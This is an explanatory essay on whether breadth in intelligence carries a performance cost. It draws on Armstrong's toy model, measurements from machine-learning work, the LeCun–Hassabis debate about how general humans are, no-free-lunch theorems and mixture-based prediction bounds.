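# Is General Intelligence Costly, and Could Better Integration Produce Agents More General Than Humans?

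## What it means for generality to be costly

General intelligence is the capacity to perform well across many different domains, such as conversation, chess and engine repair. A system with that capacity is a generalist, and one built or trained for a single domain is a specialist. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI-risk researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that generalising intelligence might be very hard, and that a generalist might be "pitifully inadequate as compared with a specialist". He was questioning an assumption in much of the writing about advanced AI, that a generalist would also be formidable in each domain it covers.

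Armstrong's evidence was the history of the field up to 2014. Programs had mastered chess without understanding anything else, a computer had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars could drive through traffic but do little else. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) now describes general-purpose systems that write software, pass licensing exams in law and medicine, and converse in many languages. It also calls these systems "jagged", because the same system can excel on a hard benchmark and fail at a basic task. Since broad systems now exist, the part of Armstrong's question that remains open is what their breadth costs.

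### Four claims

The question contains four claims, which discussions often run together:

- Breadth lowers performance at a fixed budget.
- The loss is large.
- Engineers can join specialists cheaply.
- The joined system would be broader than a human.

The words "at a fixed budget" matter because breadth causes a loss in performance when resources are scarce, but need not when a system has enough of them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem that a generalist that predicts text as well as possible over a mixture of tasks matches every specialist on each task in the mixture. The generalist's excess error on a task cannot fall below zero, so the average over tasks can be zero only if the excess is zero on each.

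Only measurement can show how large the loss is. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes a measure called the Generalizability Cost, which is the specialist's accuracy on each task minus the generalist's, averaged over all the tasks. An average loss of one percentage point and a loss of fifty would both confirm that breadth lowers performance, but only the second would support Armstrong's worry. A negative value would mean that training on many tasks had helped.

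A large loss in performance from generality would matter less if separate models were easy to connect. If one model does badly when it has to learn everything, a developer could train several models separately and connect them. Armstrong raised this objection himself and called networked specialists his standard argument for AI risk. He gave two others: a system might be very good at programming special-purpose sub-programs, or it might approximate AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent that no computer can run in full. But he doubted that very different intelligences connect easily, and pointed to the trouble people have in working with computers.

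The comments under his post made that doubt more specific. One reader pointed out that mathematicians have an optimal method for combining expert predictors, the weighted majority algorithm. The reply was that this method combines predictors working on the same problem, and nobody knows the best way for a social bot and a stock-market predictor to interface. Another commenter gave the example of a voyage like Columbus's. Separate predictors could advise on courting royal patrons, inspecting ships and testing the crew, but something still has to decide how much time to spend on each.

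The claim about exceeding humans also depends on what limits people, and how general people are is disputed. One commenter proposed that humans learn a new skill by mapping it onto a few kinds of thinking native to the brain. A person with a few more native domains, and the ability to translate between them, might then seem superintelligent. An entry titled *general intelligence* instead attributes human breadth to a central capability for learning domains that evolution never programmed as instincts. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, while a human looks at both and imagines a dam with a honeycomb structure. If this second view is right, joined specialists could still lack the capability that makes people general.

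### Armstrong's toy model

Armstrong added a small numerical model after an objection from a commenter, Wei Dai. Wei Dai argued that if specialised minds were so effective, evolution should have filled the world's niches with them, yet humans took up chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong concluded that a mind very weak in one ability would lose to a more rounded one. He therefore scored three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) from 0 to 100 and defined a system's power as their product, so that a very low score in any one of them greatly reduces the system's power.

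He then asked the reader to suppose that three quite different systems take equal effort to build. The table shows their power and two ways of joining a pair of specialists.

| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced generalist | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| Specialist | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly joined | (21, 21, 5) | 2,205 |
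| Two specialists, joined without loss | (100, 100, 5) | 50,000 |

The specialist beats the balanced generalist, even though the formula favours balance, because the model assumes that the same effort yields 110 points in total for the specialist and only 30 for the generalist. Armstrong offered possible reasons for this difference. High social intelligence might be fairly easy to build but delicate, so that adding spatial ability disrupts it, or a system might improve itself more readily in a narrow domain. These are possibilities, and the greater effort required for breadth is an assumption that the model does not derive.

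Whether a combined system beats a single specialist depends on how much ability is lost in joining them. Combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) badly gives a system weaker than either specialist, while combining them without loss gives one twenty times as strong. The combined system breaks even when both strong abilities score about 22.4. Each specialist scores 95 points above the floor of 5 in its own field, so the combined system needs to keep only about 18% of that advantage to beat a single specialist. Armstrong's example keeps about 17%, so his pessimistic verdict holds, but a slightly better method of joining would reverse it. The comparison also leaves out effort. Building two specialists takes twice the work of building one, and the model does not specify how strong a single system would be if a developer put double the work into it.

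All of these numbers are stipulated. As a measured example, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that averaging the learned numbers inside two specialist models kept 75% of their gains, while averaging three kept 61% and averaging four kept 52%. Keeping 75% in Armstrong's model would give a power of about 29,000. This comparison is only suggestive, because those specialists were all variants of one starting model, whereas Armstrong was worried about joining minds that differ in kind.

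Armstrong thought general intelligence was possible and still the greatest worry, but added that the most effective and dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of generality with an overwhelming advantage in one field. The philosopher Susan Schneider has since described something close to his (100, 5, 5). According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she calls it "savant" AI, meaning AI that is superhuman in restricted applications and far below people elsewhere.

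### How developers build a general model

Measuring the cost of breadth in machines requires a few terms. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights and a few other learned numbers are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters over very many examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

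Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model an enormous and varied set of text, images or sound, and the model learns broad information about the world. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines this "base model", for instance by training it further on a chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

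A developer can make a specialist either by training a model on one domain from the start or by fine-tuning a general model on, for example, radiological images. The fine-tuned model has already benefited from broad pre-training. When it beats the general model it came from, that is some evidence that a final round of specialisation helps, but poor evidence that breadth was a handicap.

### What breadth can be paid in

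A model needs training data from each domain it is to cover, and Bengio and colleagues find that current systems underperform in languages that are rarer in their training data. More data also requires more training. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) reports a small controlled comparison of networks that learned to predict how materials deform internally. The quickest specialist, trained on one type of microstructure, reached an error of 1% after 3,264 training steps. A generalist trained on all four types needed 9,984 steps, about three times as many, but four specialists would have needed at least 13,056 in total.

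**Memory.** A model has a limited number of parameters for storing what it learns. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (2026) studies an idealised version of this limit, where a system can keep only R bits of information about its input. A specialist that encodes only k features of the input can use R/k bits for each. With 12 bits, a specialist encoding three features has four bits for each, while a generalist encoding twelve has one. The specialist has an advantage only if the evaluation gives the features it encodes more than average weight.

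The same stored model can use very different amounts of computation per answer. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It produced an average of 627 tokens per reply in ordinary conversation and 7,035 when it reasoned through problems. The parameters took up the same amount of memory in both cases, but the energy per reply rose from 95 to 2,192 joules.

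**Energy.** Energy use does not exactly follow either computing or memory. The clearest cases are mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each input. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model of this type, with 30 billion parameters and about 3 billion active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, which activates all of its parameters. But a much larger mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters used more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model, because it needed extra chips just to hold its parameters.

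The saving can disappear on small devices. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, which activates 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters, with a conventional model of 1 billion. OLMoE used about 2.1 times as much energy per token, even though the two models do similar amounts of arithmetic. The paper attributes the difference to fetching weights from OLMoE's larger set of parameters. Holding breadth in rarely used parameters may therefore add little to energy use in a data centre but a lot on a portable device.

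Specialists that work together have to spend resources exchanging information. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the number of tokens each agent has for reasoning per round in a team of language-model agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and send each other messages. The formula subtracts the tokens used for instructions and message histories from the total budget, then divides the rest by the number of agents times the number of rounds. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and an overhead of 500 per agent, one agent working alone has 9,500 tokens for reasoning, while four agents working over three rounds have about 667 each per round.

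Messages can also lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that a message computed from some material cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material itself. Tran and Kiela then gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct across models and tests, and the best team design averaged 38.0%. The single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning. According to the paper, teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context, or when the team uses more computation.

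The theorem applies only when every message derives from material the single agent already has. It does not cover a specialist that knows something the single agent does not, which is the case in which joining specialists looks attractive. Coordination also does not always slow a system down. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 seconds per query, compared with 21.8 seconds for the same model alone and 32.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model alone. The lone models had to process the whole conversation again at each turn, while the team passed short prompts.

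### Transfer and interference

Whether generality is costly also depends on how the tasks affect one another. Positive transfer occurs when learning one task improves performance on another. Interference, which machine-learning papers also call negative transfer, occurs when learning or doing one task worsens performance on another. If transfer outweighs interference, a generalist can need less data than specialists or outperform them.

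The two effects can have the same cause. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun et al., 2025) gives the example of a French speaker learning Italian. Knowing French helps more than knowing Korean would, because French is more like Italian, but Italian words may then slip into the speaker's French. In the experiment, people and neural networks learned one rule, then a second, and then returned to the first. When the rules were similar, both people and networks learned the second faster but were more likely to misapply it when they returned to the first. The networks had reused the same internal representation for both rules, which sped up learning but overwrote what they had learned before. When the rules were very different, the networks formed a separate representation, learned the second rule more slowly and kept the first intact.

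Similarity between tasks can also help. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* found that a network learned faster when two tasks shared both their dimensions and their structure, in effect treating them as one task. Interference came when the dimensions were similar but not identical. The number of domains is therefore a poor guide to how much breadth impairs performance, and adding a closely related domain may cause more interference than adding an unrelated one. Interference also depends on the order of training. The kind Holton and colleagues measured arises when one task follows another, and a developer who mixes all the tasks together from the start may see much less of it.

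### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems can show what any system must give up under stated assumptions, but real tasks may not meet those assumptions. No-free-lunch theorems, for example, rule out a learner that does well in every possible environment, which is far more than anyone needs. Comparisons between animal species provide evidence about the trade-offs involved in evolving large brains and varied ways of life, though species differ in many respects at once. Experiments on people can isolate transfer and interference by varying the tasks each group learns, but they are usually short and use artificial material.

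Machine-learning experiments come closest to testing whether breadth lowers performance at a fixed budget, because a researcher can hold the model and its training constant and change only the number of tasks. Most of these experiments, however, use models far smaller than the leading ones. Comparisons of released systems include the leading models, but developers disclose little about how they built them, so a difference in score may reflect a difference in spending. Attempts to join specialists measure how much of each specialist's advantage remains after joining, a quantity for which Armstrong had to make up a value.

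## How general humans are, and what would count as more general

Whether joined specialists could be more general than people depends on how general people are, and researchers disagree about that. Some treat the human mind as the best existing example of general intelligence, while others think it seems general only to humans.

### The case that humans are specialists

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also called the concept meaningless, but he exempted the general factor, the single statistical dimension behind much of the correlation among people's scores on different tests. That factor describes how people differ,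 so it could exist even if the whole species were narrow.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an educated adult can plan, move around, reason abstractly and understand a scene, and these abilities serve many goals. The second is that people can train for very different pursuits, such as medicine, plumbing and chess. They think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it.

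Their evidence starts with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do badly at things people find easy, such as walking, and well at things people find hard, such as chess. They infer that walking is a difficult problem but feels easy because it mattered for survival and evolution refined it.

Chess is also their main example of the limits of human training. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, yet the best programs play far better, and writing such a program is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to brains lacking the memory and speed to search a branching tree of moves and replies. On this view, people overlook such weaknesses because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

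Goldfeder and colleagues therefore want AI developers to stop aiming at generality. They argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and that planning is so hard in the worst case that a planner does better by ignoring most possible environments. They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

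### What losing at chess shows

Losing to a chess engine shows that a person is less skilled at chess, but it shows narrowness only if the standard is matching the best program. By that standard, someone who was second best in the world at ten thousand activities would have no breadth at all. Chess is within the human range if the standard is a good amateur game, since people can reach that level through practice. A failure to learn chess would be clearer evidence of narrowness, but Carlsen did learn it.

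A stronger version of the argument is about how well people turn brainpower into skill. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that a brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If the estimate was right, Kasparov's brain had ample computing power for chess but could not apply enough of it. Yudkowsky noted that brains are very poor at moving processing power between subsystems. In that case, chess does reveal a kind of specialisation, because a player cannot freely reassign the parts of the brain that handle vision and movement to the game.

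A fair test must also leave out tasks that no system can do. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong argued that people are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). The reply in the comments was that nothing with limited computing power could predict it either. Chess is better evidence of human limits, because machines can play it well.

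Blind spots are a good reason not to measure generality by introspection. But people can discover some of them by comparing themselves with animals and machines. Goldfeder and colleagues name several, including echolocation and statistical inference with many variables, but nobody knows how many remain.

### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is performance across all computable environments, The Decoder reports. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but claimed that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On the chess example, he said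 it was amazing that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say that even if they were, people could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. A simple calculation supports this last point. Sixty yes-or-no questions have about 1.15 × 10^18 possible combinations of answers, and a rule that assigns an arbitrary yes or no to each combination would take about 144 million gigabytes to store.

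Neither argument helps much in comparing people with machines. An old home computer with enough external storage and unlimited time could also learn anything computable, by trying every possible program until one fitted the data. Hassabis's criterion therefore does not separate a person from a home computer. The limits that Goldfeder and colleagues describe apply to every physical system, so they cannot show that people are narrower than a machine could be. Most arbitrary rules are also useless. People and machines should be compared by how much they can learn about useful problems with realistic amounts of time and data.

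The two sides nearly agree on that question. A system that could adapt to exceed humans at everything they do would be more general than humans in the ordinary sense, although Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". More substantively, they predict that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that task. AlphaFold beat earlier methods, but its success doesn't show how a broad system with the same budget would have done. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception for a broad system that sends different inputs to specialised parts of itself. This exception is large, because such a system could still be broader than a person.

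### Generality as a matter of degree

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that humans are not universal and cannot match the best chess programs. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that generality comes in degrees and that humans have far more of it than other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Humans did not evolve to do either, but they have built machines that fly faster and dive deeper.

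They also see some machines as more general than others. The chess computer Deep Blue could not even play draughts. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, broke records in chess and also did well at Atari games, though it could not fetch milk from a shop.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate generality with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can find her way anywhere and plan around traffic. Beth spends longer planning each route, which is worthwhile only if she often goes somewhere new. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system learns instead of how much it knows, though they admit that nobody has a mature theory of generality or a way to quantify it.

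The comparison with falcons and whales credits the human mind with aircraft and submarines, which many people developed by building on earlier knowledge. Armstrong observed in his post that people with computers, or in organisations, are closer to general intelligence than individuals are. An AI system could therefore be more general than one unaided person but less general than a company of people with computers.

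### One general method or many narrow ones

Even if humans are fairly general, they may not have a single general method. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory forum post, contrasts the compact hypothesis, that one efficient method of problem-solving works across the domains of the real world, with the ensemble hypothesis, that general intelligence consists of selecting, producing and combining narrow problem-solvers. If the compact hypothesis is true, getting better at prediction in one domain helps in others, whereas under the ensemble hypothesis a mind has to learn each domain more or less separately, so breadth still takes a lot of resources.

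The post favours the ensemble hypothesis for human perception. Damage to one brain region can destroy a person's ability to recognise faces but leave object recognition largely intact, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A general learner that saw mostly human faces might also become narrow in this way, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The post also reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks such as reading braille. So we can't tell from specialised circuits in an adult brain whether a general learning process produced them.

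*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* takes the opposite position, that nearly all humans have an algorithm for general intelligence. If so, their limits come from the brain's computing power and from the algorithm's inability to rewrite their instincts. A machine with the same algorithm, more computing power and full access to its own workings could be more general than humans without any new principle.

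A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested an intermediate possibility, that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be generally intelligent itself but could produce specialised modules for new domains. A system that did this well would perform well in many domains even though it was designed for a single task.

### When breadth pays

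Breadth is most valuable when nobody knows which tasks will come up. Suppose a specialist scores 90 on its own task and 10 on any other, while a generalist scores 50 on everything. If ten tasks are equally likely, the specialist's expected score is 18 and the generalist's is 50. The specialist does better only if its own task has more than a 50% chance of coming up. This advantage of breadth shrinks when a developer can quickly train or switch to a new specialist, because a wrong guess about the task then does less harm.

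Shared knowledge is another reason to build a generalist. Shakespeare wrote only 154 sonnets, so a system built to write Shakespearean sonnets has to learn most of its English from other texts. With a trillion sonnets, a developer could train it on nothing else. The shortage favours broad training, but the developer can still specialise the model afterwards. Using one system also avoids the work of deciding which specialist does what and passing information between them.

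Some abilities also help in many domains. Yudkowsky describes a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, where a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest. Improving one such ability might therefore broaden a system more than adding domains one at a time.

Wei Dai's argument about the niches that evolution left for humans to fill suggests that breadth has been useful at least once. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that humans gained power slowly, as each generation added to what earlier ones knew. One response was that increases in ability show little sign of diminishing returns up to the level of John von Neumann, a mathematician who made major contributions in several fields. Armstrong doubted that this applies to AI, because human abilities are correlated and a machine's need not be.

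The niche argument also has a gap, because human generalists moved into chemical engineering without competing against a specialist species. Evolution takes a very long time to produce such a species, but a firm could train an AI specialist in chemical engineering much sooner. The history of human success therefore shows only that generalists can succeed where they have no specialist competitors.

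### Adding native domains

People find some kinds of information much easier to handle than others. They take in a three-dimensional scene at a glance but have to work through a computer program step by step. The commenter who proposed the skill acquisition module also imagined a person with extra native domains.

Yudkowsky had made a related argument more than a decade earlier. In a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he described a "codic cortex", a counterpart of the visual cortex for computer code. It would detect simple features of code and then the larger features they form, much as the visual system builds up from edges to objects, but it would not turn goals into designs. *Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post, explains the idea with the example of a camera above a robot football match. The camera only sends signals, so the system still needs a way to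 find the ball and the robots in them.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* uses colour vision to explain what makes a sense useful. Natural surfaces vary in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, while the human eye has only three colour channels. But natural light varies along three dimensions, so three channels are enough for a surface to look the same colour at midday and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense is useful because it picks out what stays the same when the raw signal changes.

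He applied this to code with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A programmer can compute it with a function that calls itself or with a loop that keeps track of the last two numbers. The two programs look quite different, and human programmers need abstract reasoning to work out that they are the same. A mind with a sense for code would see them as the same thing, just as a person sees the same chess pawn after tilting it. Yudkowsky thought a machine with such a sense might write programs better than people do, even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

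The same argument applies to data with many variables. People already map data into a native domain when they draw a graph and look for a trend. But a graph has only two or three spatial dimensions, so someone with a table of 200 variables has to look at a few at a time. A mind that could perceive all 200 together might notice clusters that none of these partial views reveal. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argued more broadly that evolution has explored only a tiny subset of possible programs, which leaves many kinds of specialised intelligence for engineers to build.

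How much this would add to generality depends on the mapping between domains. Six native domains form 15 pairs and nine form 36, although many pairs may have no useful connection. Without any mapping, a code sense would help only with code. The commenter also argued that a person with new native domains would have to invent the mappings alone, since no teacher would explain anything in those terms. In Yudkowsky's account, new senses extend a mind that can already reason across domains. He did not believe that a developer could reproduce general intelligence by building a separate subsystem for each kind of problem.

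People can also get some of the benefit of a built-in sense from tools. A compiler checks code, and statistical software finds clusters in 200 dimensions. A built-in sense would improve on these tools mainly if it were faster or let the mind use more of the result. Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a sense for code, whereas current language models learned to write software from examples. Experiments on their internal workings could test whether training has given them anything like a codic cortex.

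### Three tests of superhuman generality

"More general than a human" can mean at least three things, and each suggests a different test:

- **Expert count:** the system performs above expert level in more domains than a person does.
- **Weakest score:** the system's score in its worst domain is higher than the person's score in theirs.
- **Learning speed:** the system reaches a given level in an unfamiliar domain with less time or data.

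The invented scores below show that these tests can give different results. Each domain is scored from 0 to 100, with expert level at 80, and the last column gives the hours of training needed to score 50 in a new domain.

| | Maths | Coding | Medicine | Negotiation | Repairs | Expert count | Weakest score | Hours to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 30 | 85 | 60 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
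| System A | 98 | 97 | 95 | 60 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 400 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 150 |
| System C | 30 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 20 |

Each system beats the person on exactly one test. System A is an expert in three domains but nearly useless at repairs. System B has no serious weakness and no expertise. System C knows less than the person and learns five times as fast. An average would hide these differences, since System A has the highest average, 71, despite its score of 5 for repairs.

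System A resembles the "savant" AI that Susan Schneider describes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* contrasts savant AI with superintelligence, which exceeds humans in nearly all domains. It also reports that Schneider rejects the assumption that AI must progress from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. A system could have a superhuman expert count for years while its weakest score remained far below a person's. This weakness would matter most in projects that need every ability at once, where one failure can ruin the whole plan.

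The two sides of the debate come closest to agreeing on learning speed as a test of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their measure, and Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasize learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun has said that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. That test is even stricter because it allows no practice.

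All three tests depend on choices that can change the result. Dividing mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics would raise System A's expert count without giving it any new ability. Adding echolocation to the list would lower the person's weakest score to almost zero. A machine might learn a game in fewer hours than a person but need millions more practice rounds, so whether it learns faster depends on whether we count hours or rounds. The time taken to score 50 also would not show whether a fast learner stops improving early. Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions based on performance partly because testing them would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But their own measure also requires a list, and they leave open which tasks count as useful.

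Whether a system counts as more general than humans also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or groups. Different people set the expert standard in each domain, and few individuals reach that standard in more than one or two. A system with expert scores in ten domains would therefore be broader than almost any individual, but not necessarily broader than a university's faculty.

Adding a native domain would affect each test differently. A sense for code could bring a system above expert level in programming and so raise its expert count. It would raise the system's weakest score only if programming had been its weakest domain. It would speed up learning in other domains only if the system could translate unfamiliar problems into code and translate the answers back.

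## What mathematics says about the price of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case against generality on the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems correctly show that no learner can be good at everything in a world without regularities. But in more orderly worlds, a broad learner can make very few extra prediction errors, though it may need an enormous amount of computing time.

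### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known version concerns programs that search for the best of many options by trying them one at a time, without repeats. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all such programs perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A program that does better than average on one class of problems must therefore do worse than average on the rest taken together.

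Wolpert had published a similar result in 1996 for learning from examples, and a small case shows the idea. Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

| Labels of A and B | Labellings that remain | Cases in which C is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 1 of 2 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1 of 2 |
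| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1 of 2 |

Whatever the learner sees, C is still 1 in half the remaining cases. A learner that always guesses that C matches B is right on four labellings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and a learner that always guesses the opposite is right on the other four. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* (artint.info) generalises this count to any two learners. Among the labellings that fit the evidence, each learner does better than the other on the same number.

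*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the result as a formula. If there are Y possible labels and every labelling is equally likely, any learner will on average mislabel (Y − 1)/Y of the points it has not seen. That is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten, which is no better than random guessing.

The result depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. The labels are then like separate coin tosses, so the ones a learner has seen carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each have a 40% chance, and the other six labellings share the remaining 20%. After a learner sees two 1s, C has about a 92% chance of being 1, and guessing that C matches B becomes a good strategy.

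### Why structured worlds escape the theorems

Lattimore and Hutter propose giving more weight to simple problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of data. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses would probably take a program about a million bits long. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a weighting in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

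Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learner beats random guessing under Solomonoff's weighting. They call this first result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show by how much. They then describe a better method, which chooses the simplest labelling that fits the examples. No computer can carry out this method exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

Even with its preference for simplicity, this idealised method needs examples from across the range it has to cover. Suppose the correct label for each of the sixteen four-digit binary strings is its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is to label everything 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If it sees a random selection of the strings, it will probably find the true rule.

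All this would be irrelevant if real problems looked random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether they do by compressing the labels of real data sets. Random data almost never compress. A random string has at most a 1 in 524,288 chance of being printable by a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Using neural networks, the researchers compressed the labels of photographs, and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the size random labels would need.

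Goldblum and colleagues also looked for structure that very different domains share. They rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on web pages into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned from the tables, and the researchers proved a limit on the networks' error that accounted for most of their performance. Language models also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences, even with random weights, before any training. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a general version of this reply, that a learner need only assume that its world has some structure, not which kind.

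This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems make general learners impossible, but it does not show that a general learner matches a specialist given the same resources. A vision network can learn from a table, but it might need far more examples than a learner whose inductive bias suits tables. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data.

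### Hedging among specialists

A developer who has many specialists but doesn't know which one suits the data can use all of them and shift trust towards those that do well. The extra loss from this strategy is easy to derive when the specialists predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each specialist gives a probability to every possible symbol, and its loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three for 1/8. A predictor's total loss is therefore −log2 of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

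A Bayesian mixture of N predictors starts with a weight of 1/N on each and forecasts with their weighted average. After each symbol, it multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x is therefore the plain average of the predictors' probabilities, which cannot be less than the best predictor's share of that average:

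P_mix(x) = (1/N) × [P_1(x) + … + P_N(x)] ≥ (1/N) × P_best(x)

Taking −log2 of both sides gives:

loss of mixture ≤ loss of best predictor + log2(N)

With 1,024 predictors, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them over the whole sequence, however long it is. Over 10,000 symbols, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

A similar guarantee covers other kinds of prediction, as long as the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1 and the loss of the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. The exponentially weighted forecaster averages the forecasts of N predictors, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss so far. With a well-chosen rate of shrinking, its total loss over T rounds exceeds the best predictor's by at most √(T ln N / 2). For 1,024 predictors and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186, or under 0.02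 a round. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent has chosen to make the forecaster do badly.

| Predictors | Mixture's extra loss in total (bits) | Forecaster's extra loss per round, over 10,000 rounds | Predictors to run each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.019 | 1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.026 | 1,048,576 |

As the last column shows, the system has to run all 1,024 predictors in every round to update the weights, while a developer who knew the best one in advance would run only that one. The loss grows logarithmically with the number of specialists, but computation and memory grow linearly.

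Running one predictor at a time saves computation but slows learning, because the system gets feedback only on the predictor it ran. The best possible guarantee then grows with √(TN) instead of √(T ln N). In the example, √(TN) is 3,200, or 0.32 a round, ignoring a constant factor. A real system can often do better by using the input to choose a predictor, since a chess position is easy to tell from a legal question.

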